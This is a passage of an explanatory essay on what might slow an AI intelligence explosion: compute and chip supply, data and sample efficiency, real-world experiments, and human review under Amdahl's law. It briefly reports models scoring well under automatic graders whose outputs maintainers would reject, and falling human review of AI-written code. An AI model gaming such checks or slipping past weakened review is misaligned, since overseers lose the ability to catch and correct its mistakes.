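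The data are too weak to show which of these accounts is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly records of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but any change in it over time would. A constant fraction also means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

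The first estimate is fragile too, falling to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper describes that result as qualitatively similar, although it implies a ceiling instead of an explosion. With equal weights, the ceiling would be over 300-fold, so the practical difference might be small. But companies with thousands of employees provide little evidence about how 20 million AI researchers would use the same chips.

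Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and models of the feedback loop often leave out compute limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour but sets aside limits on training and experimental compute. If such a model predicts an intelligence explosion, the prediction therefore holds only if there is enough compute.

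Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from reanalysing old spending data. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

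### Ways round a shortage of experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute shortage one of the strongest objections to the idea that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson, whose paper Forethought also published, think AI researchers might find ways around the shortage.

One way around limited computing power is to run smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. If tests on that scale were informative enough, a laboratory could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one at full size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in the compute each experiment needs doesn't change the condition for an explosion. The laboratory can run more experiments at the start, but that number still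 doesn't grow with the AI workforce. For it to keep growing, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. OpenAI was also predicting how a larger model of a known type would perform, which is probably easier than predicting whether an untried design will overtake the current one at full scale.

AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments by removing bugs before a test starts, studying each result in more depth, and stopping a run as soon as its outcome is clear. About 20 of the 700 experiments in autoresearch's longer run led to improvements, so an agent that tried only ideas that worked would make about 35 times as many discoveries with the same chips. That is the most an agent could gain by avoiding failed experiments, and choosing the right experiments takes the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

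More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each test needs. If a model the size of GPT-3 could be trained on a laptop, any researcher with one could run experiments at that scale. Whether this helps depends on whether small experiments are informative enough or researchers must test models near the frontier, the issue that divides Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Eth and Davidson concede that if the leading model were a "GPT-12", tests on a GPT-3 might reveal little, and researchers might need to train something like a GPT-10. Chan and colleagues add that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and final training runs in the same proportion. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, that leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged.

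Finally, research could move towards methods that need little compute, such as fine-tuning or improving the software around a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by improving the software around its language model, without retraining the model itself. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers with plenty of time and few chips might abandon machine learning and design AI systems by hand. Nobody has made that approach competitive, but Eth and Davidson argue that this is partly because the supply of chips has grown much faster than the number of researchers.

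These replies make a short burst of rapid progress more plausible than an explosion on fixed hardware. A laboratory could save a lot of compute by choosing tests better and running them at a smaller scale, but an explosion requires savings that keep growing. Eth and Davidson's range for *r* on fixed hardware allows either outcome.

### Algorithms that need scale

Computing power may have contributed to past algorithmic progress in another way. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the discoveries responsible.

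The researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes, including the switch to the Transformer from an older type of network called an LSTM, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for three improvements the researchers had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

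Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at several sizes and found most of the missing gain. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, an early Transformer would have an advantage of about 350-fold. Chinchilla scaling, the discovery that developers should increase training data in step with model size, contributed another factor of 3.7 at that scale. In all, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Both give larger gains to developers with more chips.

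So two discoveries that became more valuable each year as developers bought more computing power may account for most of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries. If so, Eth and Davidson were right to lower their estimate of *r* for a fixed supply of chips.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure there is no progress after the first model.

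The exact figures are uncertain because the largest network in these experiments had 29 million adjustable values, tiny by 2023 standards, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extended to 2023-sized networks. LSTMs might also do better at scale after years of tuning like that given to Transformers. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

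If the supply of compute stopped growing, algorithms of this kind would stop becoming more valuable. New ones would also be harder to find, because an algorithm that wins only at a large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability *C* depends on training compute *T* and the quality of algorithms *A*:

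$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With *T* at 10, raising *A* from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If it then doubles its compute, capability rises to 400.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the same history, in which developers had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, developers would look for such algorithms, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Eth and Davidson worry that this search could run out of easy discoveries, because each increase in scale used to open up new ones and a laboratory with fixed hardware would have only one set.

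The small-scale measurements slightly support the worry. Universities worked at that scale throughout the 11 years, and the 76-fold gain was only about 1.5-fold a year. But no university had millions of AI researchers working on the problem.

### Chips, buildings and power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing power used in training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the largest runs would take up about two and a half times as large a share of the world's AI computing power after three years. That share can't keep rising indefinitely, so either training runs will grow more slowly or developers will have less computing power left for everything else.

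Besides chips, a data centre needs memory to feed them data, a building with enough cooling, and a connection to a power grid that can supply it. These inputs can't replace each other, so the scarcest one limits how fast computing power can grow. If a company triples its chips but can only double its electricity supply, it can run only about twice as many chips as before. A shortage of memory or a late grid connection would also leave chips unused.

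Some of these delays are political. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion. The world's computing power has kept growing despite such obstacles, but designing better algorithms does not make a town more willing to accept a data centre.

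The supply of chips affects the speed of the self-improvement loop because it limits how quickly a model can be trained. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more. A run with ten times as much compute would take at least 30 months on the same chips. A laboratory with fixed hardware therefore can't keep making its training runs much larger without waiting years for the result. It can instead improve an existing model through shorter rounds of further training, or use better algorithms to reach the same ability with less compute. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

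### Loops that design and build chips

The limits described so far apply when AI improves only software. AI could also help remove them by producing more computing power. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops, which would run at very different speeds.

| Loop | What AI improves | What delays the next turn | Rough time per turn |
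|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the software around a model | Experiments and training runs | Days to months |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Design, testing, manufacture and installation | Years |
| Chip production | The number of chips that factories and robots turn out | Construction of factories, power supplies and data centres | Years |

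In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the software loop as the classic scenario. Chan and colleagues also focus on it, because a laboratory can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction.

Faster thinking would shorten only some hardware delays. Suppose a new chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture and install. If AI designs chips 100 times faster, the whole cycle shrinks from three years to just over one. Any further speed-up in design would hardly matter until manufacturing and installation also became faster.

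The hardware loops may make up for their slowness with higher returns, since Davidson's historical estimates of *r* for computing hardware were well above Eth and Davidson's range for software. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the hardware estimates count all research spending, much of which paid for increasingly expensive experiments. An AI workforce would increase research labour without automatically increasing the other spending. Still, hardware progress could continue long after software gains on fixed chips had run out.

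Adding chips makes AI progress faster but does not necessarily make it accelerate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, their combined effect grows ninefold a year, a very fast but constant rate. Progress would accelerate only if computing power grew at an increasing rate or the extra chips sped up software research. The boost to software research could come first if experiments are the main bottleneck, because each new data centre would let a large AI workforce test ideas it had lacked the computing power to try.

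### Revenue that buys more computing power

Companies don't need AI to design or build chips in order to get more of them, because they can buy chips with the money that better models earn. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration by adding up the strengths of three feedback loops:

1. More capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable.
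2. More capable AI earns money that pays for training compute and data.
3. More capable AI earns money that pays for the computing power used in research.

Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If the strengths were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the total would be 1.1, although the software loop alone would fade. The second loop doesn't involve better algorithms, but in principle it could cause acceleration by itself if each gain in capability brought in enough money to buy a larger one.

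Nobody has measured these strengths well. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, roughly as fast as the world's AI computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues note that laboratories fund most of their spending with investors' money, so the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn as well as on what it earns now. Investors can fund chips years before the revenue arrives, or stop while the models are still improving.

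A single laboratory can also get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but if all of them bid more, much of the extra money goes to higher prices until factories can increase production. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia supplies a huge share of AI chips, so the laboratories are largely bidding for one company's output.

The size of the economy eventually limits spending on AI. If that spending were 1% of the world's output and tripled every year while output barely grew, it would reach about 81% after four years. Spending would have to slow long before then unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Cunningham and colleagues call reaching this limit "running out of GDP".

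The revenue loop is also slower than software progress. Customers need time to adopt a new model, and the data centres funded by their spending take years to build. A six-month burst of software progress would end before the revenue from it had added much computing power. A laboratory could get chips sooner by renting them from other companies or diverting them from its paying customers, but diverting them would reduce the revenue meant to pay for more chips.

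## Limits from data and real-world experiments

More chips help an AI learn only if it has data to learn from. AlphaZero could always play another game, but a drug trial may run for years before it produces one result. A factory can test a new process only as fast as its machines work, and a company that loses a contract in a negotiation can't try again with a different opening offer. If an AI needed as many attempts at such work as AlphaZero needed at chess, it would have to wait for tens of millions of results.

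The wait for real-world experiments might be short if the AI could learn from far fewer of them. People are much more sample-efficient than today's AI models, meaning they need much less data to reach a given level of skill.

### How much people and models learn from

A child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), while developers routinely train language models on trillions. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), AI will probably still have poor sample efficiency when it first matches human AI researchers. Forethought estimates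 that current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

Part of this gap exists because developers want a model to contain far more knowledge than any one person has. But models need a lot of text even to learn basic grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes a small model that, after training on about 230 billion words, scored 74% on a grammar test where guessing gives about 50%. A child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13.

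Such comparisons are rough, because a child also sees, touches and talks to people. Frank lists these among the possible explanations, along with concepts that children may have before they learn any language. Richer input can't be the whole answer. Dwarkesh Podcast's *the sample efficiency black hole* points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in much less language than the 200 million tokens it estimates for a typical person, yet are just as intelligent. Children also seem to get better at learning. Their vocabulary grows faster the more they have heard, whereas a language model's does not, even when researchers train it on speech addressed to children.

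Bigger models need less data, so perhaps size alone could close the gap. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the podcast puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion adjustable values. But the standard formula for a language model's prediction error, *L*, has separate terms for size and data:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_1}{N^{a}} + \frac{c_2}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to experiments. When a developer balances size and data well, the two fractions are about equal. An infinitely large network would remove the first fraction, so the second could nearly double without making the model worse. With *b* at about 0.28, as the Chinchilla experiments found, the model would then need roughly a tenth as much data. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would therefore take a different way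 of learning.

Reinforcement learning lets a model produce its own practice, but the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that in reinforcement learning on tasks a machine can check, a model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it receives one bit of information, such as whether its answer was right.

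### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because a mind can't improve far without its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

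Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that the human brain is specialized for human life, and he doubts that it would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus. He adds that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, improving an AI's "brain" without changing its body and surroundings is like speeding up a conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

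Yudkowsky replies that the theorem counts every imaginable world equally, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. The real world has patterns, and some learners can find many more of them than others. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the flips so far. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it sets the chance of heads at

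$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so 150 heads and 75 tails give 151/227, or about 67%. This rule works for a coin with any bias, at the cost of some poor early guesses. It would never notice a coin that alternated strictly between heads and tails, which a person would spot quickly. So people are more general learners than Laplace's rule, and something else could be more general than people.

Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience of a new situation, but says this doesn't mean it needs enough to slow it down. An AI might need three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and that would hardly matter. His logic is sound, but it leaves open how much experience an AI would need. The amount matters, as his own example of Laplace's rule shows. The rule takes a couple of hundred flips to get close to a coin's true bias. Flipping a coin that often takes minutes, but running that many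 clinical trials one after another could take centuries.

Chollet next argues that people's circumstances, not their brains, limit what they achieve. Very intelligent people don't take over the world, and most don't solve great scientific problems. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he says that Einstein became a great scientist because his genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he could otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

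Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too alike for this comparison to reveal much. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that humans couldn't reach the Moon. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He expects progress would speed up perhaps 50-fold, since the researchers would have to choose smaller tests. The chimpanzee comparison shows that differences between people can't set an upper limit on intelligence. But the 50-fold figure is a guess that depends on how much researchers can learn from small tests, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with data from real laboratories.

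Chollet's last argument is about systems that already improve themselves, such as science, which produces technology that gives scientists better instruments and computers. He says science uses exponentially more resources while its output grows only linearly, because each improvement exposes a new bottleneck and discoveries get harder. As evidence, he cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The rate of important discoveries stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine.

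The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains great influence, but thinks scientific progress has accelerated. Scientists use their discoveries to make more. Quantum physics, for example, led to better computers, which physicists then used for simulations. Yudkowsky mostly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single unified AI. He also points to the world economy, which likewise feeds its output back into itself and has grown exponentially.

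Economic growth refutes Chollet's broader claim that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But an explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise, so steady exponential growth isn't a precedent for one. "Linear" progress is also hard to interpret. If experts rated every halving in the price of solar power as equally important, their ratings would stay flat while the price fell exponentially. And scientists have had much the same brains throughout the history of science, so science is what Yudkowsky's 2002 paper called a weakly self-improving process. That history supports Chollet on bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of discovery, but it can't show whether researchers who also became more capable would overcome them.

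### A better learner from inside a data centre

Forethought accepts that today's methods would need an enormous amount of data to automate the whole economy, perhaps millions of examples of people doing each job. But it expects AI to replace those methods first. In its scenario, AI becomes superhuman at AI research, a job whose whole environment already exists on a laboratory's own computers. These AI systems then find a learning algorithm like the one Cunningham and colleagues imagined, at least as sample-efficient as a person, and the developer uses it to teach AI everything else.

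The argument relies on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. Networks transfer badly to new tasks, but learning algorithms transfer well, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go. Engineers developed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved among hunters, yet it can learn string theory. Forethought therefore expects a better learning algorithm to work outside the data centre even if researchers develop it on digital tasks.

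Forethought expects two problems to slow the intelligence explosion. The first is a lack of training data on new methods. AI learned today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a successor to the Transformer, there will be no comparable material about it, and a handful of AI-written papers won't be enough as long as models need so many examples to learn. An AI that matched human researchers on the old methods might do worse than they do on its own inventions. It could write thousands of worked examples to train itself, but that would take time and computing power.

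The second problem is data quality. Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations, or building exercises from complex software that people have written. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. Checking a solution to a hard problem is often easier than finding one, so this should be possible, but Forethought thinks it will be harder than collecting data from people. It adds that much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may have come from better data. If so, *r* may be lower for an AI that can't keep improving its data so easily.

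Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if such problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

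That conclusion depends on the data handicap staying the same size. With an *r* of 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the handicap grew by only 15% with each doubling, it would cancel the acceleration. It might well grow if each new method were stranger than the last, or if better examples became harder to check. It might also shrink, since a more sample-efficient AI would need fewer examples of its own inventions. Forethought's argument is much less vulnerable to a growing handicap if *r* is well above 1 than if it is close to 1.

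Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the start of an explosion. Developers have plenty of code, but few records of how good researchers choose experiments. They might have to record researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of the job.

Forethought expects data collection to be quick after an intelligence explosion. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would get more than 300 years of experience of every job. Firms might refuse to share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought expects AI companies to pay well for the data, or to train a separate AI that only the firm supplying it can use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

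### Whether a data centre has the right problems

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that this plan would fail because the data needed for most valuable work doesn't exist, so being able to learn from less of it doesn't help. The internet holds a vast amount of advice about negotiating or running a company, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing it. Training on such advice, he writes, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself.

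Some of the missing knowledge may be hard to write down. The blog Wyclif's Dust gives negotiation, sales and management as examples, and adds that people know little about how such skills carry over between jobs. A good lawyer's instincts may not help a doctor, and a town planner might have to relearn some of the job after moving from Leeds to Bristol.

In July 2026 the news site Transformer presented the two views together. In its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that data shortages would slow even the automation of AI research, because that includes running huge computer clusters and producing chips. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. In his scenario, developers would first need months of recordings, their first attempt at training would fail, and they would have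 to learn how to use this new kind of data. Enough of these delays could add several years to the process.

Forethought and Reed agree that trained networks transfer badly. They disagree about whether researchers in a data centre could tell that a new learning algorithm would also work outside it. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough to show this. Reed doubts that researchers could choose between two learning algorithms without real problems to try them on. If Forethought is right, AI needs only a modest amount of real-world data once it has a good algorithm. Reed's view implies that companies have to put AI to work throughout the economy to find that algorithm.

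The historical examples don't settle whether a method for learning from very little data would transfer to new fields. AlphaZero's algorithm worked in three board games, all with exact rules. The Transformer has worked in a much wider range of fields, but engineers trained it on large amounts of data in each one, so its success doesn't show that a method that needs little data would transfer as well. The human brain is the best example of a sample-efficient learner with a wide range, but evolution tested it on real problems. Forethought instead takes the brain as evidence that such a learner could transfer, because evolution didn't prepare it for physics or accounting, whereas AI companies would be looking for a learner that transfers.

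Forethought suggests a test in which researchers develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If the method learned all of these from about as few examples as a person needs, Forethought's position would be much stronger.

Reed's point about missing data is also weaker than it looks. A new employee usually starts without a recording of anyone doing the job and learns by doing it. An AI that learned as quickly could do the same, but it would have to take real jobs to become good at them, which is close to what Reed predicts.

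### Simulated workplaces

AI laboratories already try to simulate real-world work inside the data centre. They buy or build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model can attempt a task many times, and receive a score each time, without affecting real customers. An environment might contain a copy of a company's accounting software, a set of records and a program that checks the finished accounts.

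Building a training environment takes skilled work. Reed describes how one engineer at Mechanize, a company that makes environments for training AI, spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence this way. Finding people who know the work well enough may be a bigger obstacle than the time required, since 1,000 engineers could correct 10,000 failures in ten weeks. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that exercises in resisting attacks on AI models require experts in making such attacks, who are in limited supply. He warned that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

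AI companies are already spending money on the problem, and Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Transformer reports that the companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing power. Some people guess that generating data also takes about 20% of the companies' computing power. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, which supplies expert workers, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, though this includes its own margin and work for other kinds of customers.

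Training in a simulated workplace can still reward the wrong behavior if its scores don't match what people want. Reed cites a finding that the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A model could get much better at such exercises without maintainers accepting a much larger share of its work. Programming is also one of the easiest kinds of work to simulate. To build a convincing simulation of a hospital or a sales meeting, an AI must already understand how patients or customers behave, and it may need real experience to learn that.

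Reed thinks some information can't come from a simulation, however intelligent its designer. Nobody knows how many people will buy a new product at a given price until a company offers it, because many of them haven't yet decided. So he regards opening an actual restaurant as the only reliable test of whether an AI can run one. He probably goes too far, since past sales help companies predict future ones. But those predictions are least reliable for products unlike anything already on sale, and a superintelligence would presumably invent many of those.

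Self-driving cars show how slow learning from real-world practice can be. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more hours. *Transformer* cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which developers used a loop similar to AlphaZero's self-play but took decades, while AlphaZero took hours. One reason is that a car on a public road has to be safe while it is still learning.

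### Waiting for a drug to work

Some delays would remain even if AI learned as efficiently as people. For example, Transformer says an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. The table shows a shorter, hypothetical programme for one such drug, and what would happen if AI did all the thinking 100 times faster.

| Step | Time without AI | Time with AI | What sets the remaining time |
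|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body and design a molecule | 3 years | 11 days | Computing |
| Test the molecule on human cells | 6 months | 6 months | How fast cells grow and react |
| Test it on mice | 3 years | 3 years | How long mice live |
| Give it to volunteers and follow their health | 10 years | 10 years | How fast people age |
| Analyse the results | 1 year | 4 days | Computing |
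| Total | 17.5 years | About 13.5 years | Mostly the human trial |

Making AI another 100 times faster would save only about two more weeks. Robots could prepare the cells more quickly, but couldn't make them divide faster without changing what the experiment measured. More volunteers would make the result more precise, but wouldn't show the effects of ten years' treatment any sooner.

AI could save much more time by choosing better drugs. If researchers tried three drugs one after another and only the third worked, the human trials alone would take 30 years. An AI that picked the right drug first would save 20 of them, though a company with enough money could save the same time by testing all three at once. Researchers could also look for an early sign of slower ageing, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for people to fall ill. But they would first need evidence that the sign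 predicts later health. Old medical records might provide that evidence for known drugs, but a drug that worked in a completely new way could change the sign without helping the patient.

These savings help explain how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can expect very rapid progress even though he accepts that some experiments will cause delays. Reed reports that Amodei thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. Many biological experiments take days or weeks, and laboratories can run many of them in parallel. The forecast is least plausible for questions about topics like ageing, where a single necessary observation may take more than a decade.

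Better training methods don't depend on drug trials, so a software loop wouldn't have to wait for them. The chip loops would have to wait for physical tests of new materials and factories. An AI could also be superintelligent without knowing the result of every experiment. It could judge the available evidence far better than any biologist and still have to wait decades to find out whether its best drug against ageing worked.

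## Limits from human work, review and deliberate slowing

In 2026, even a software loop still had to wait for people, who did part of the research and checked much of the rest. That work takes time whether or not anyone wants to slow AI down. People could also choose to slow the loop deliberately. Better AI can take over human work, and a deliberate slowdown lasts only as long as people keep to it.

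### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole job runs

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days are work that only people can do. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, that part takes nine days and the project takes 19, so it runs about 5.3 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would still leave the ten days of human work, so the project could never run more than ten times faster.

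| Share of work that gets no faster | Speed-up if the rest runs 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

If people do 10% of a project's work and AI does the rest 100 times faster than they could, making the AI even faster saves little time, but cutting the human share to 1% makes the whole project more than five times faster.

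The formula assumes that each step waits for the one before. A laboratory can do better by running several projects at once, with AI working on one while people review another. If each project needs ten days of human work instead of 100, the same staff can finish ten times as many projects, even though each still takes 19 days. Running projects in parallel helps less with self-improvement, because each round starts with the model that the last round produced.

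Building a leading model takes many kinds of specialist. According to *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, an article from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, they include people who develop theory, write code, run large computer systems, find new training data and check finished models for safety. Some experiments that take people hours already take AI about half an hour, and researchers increasingly just direct the AI. But it may be some time before an AI can negotiate to buy a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

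### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies show what can happen when AI speeds up coding but people still have to check the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code.

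The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. Pull requests are also a better measure of activity than of value, although the later ones were larger and a greater share of them were features and bug fixes.

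The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests on which they left written comments fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

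The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. If the company had still required written comments on the same share of changes as before, review would have limited output growth to roughly 1.5-fold, about the growth in its pool of reviewers, instead of 3.1-fold. Amdahl's law treats the human share of the work as fixed, but a company under pressure can reduce it by checking less.

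Developers at the company reversed no larger a share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, that measure misses faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also regard the company as an upper bound on what AI can achieve elsewhere, because it paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments. Even there, AI's measured effect was 44% in newer parts of the code and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

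Human review seems to be declining in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the calculation weights by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally. But among the heaviest users of automation ("fleet operators" in the paper), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Public code may not reflect practice inside the leading laboratories, which keep most of their code private.

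AI-written code can also take more work to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. To keep its standards, a laboratory may therefore need more human review for each change while the number of changes is also growing. If it lowers its standards, its loop will run faster, but the next model may inherit mistakes that a careful reviewer would have caught.

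### The shrinking human share

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that AI will take over the remaining human work. The *Economist* article describes a scenario from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in which AI does a growing share of AI research and makes it ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times more productive. Under Amdahl's law, those are the maximum speedups when humans do 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the work. In the scenario, some tasks are hard to automate at first, but progress is by then so fast that the bottlenecks are "soon overcome".

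Suppose people do 40% of the research work, AI does the rest almost instantly, and the human share halves every six months. The speed-up starts at 2.5-fold and rises to 5, 10 and 20 over the next year and a half. If 2% of the work always needed a person, the speed-up could not exceed 50-fold. That would still fit a decade of research into about ten weeks, if nothing else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down. The need for human work can therefore prevent an explosion only if a fairly large share of the research still needs people for a long time.

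CSET's scenario assumes that speeding up the easy tasks helps AI learn the hard ones. This is plausible for engineering, since better code makes experiments easier to run. It is less clear for research judgement, where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed despite being excellent engineers. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says attempts to use AI to improve AI have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre replies that AI companies are now much closer to such leaps.

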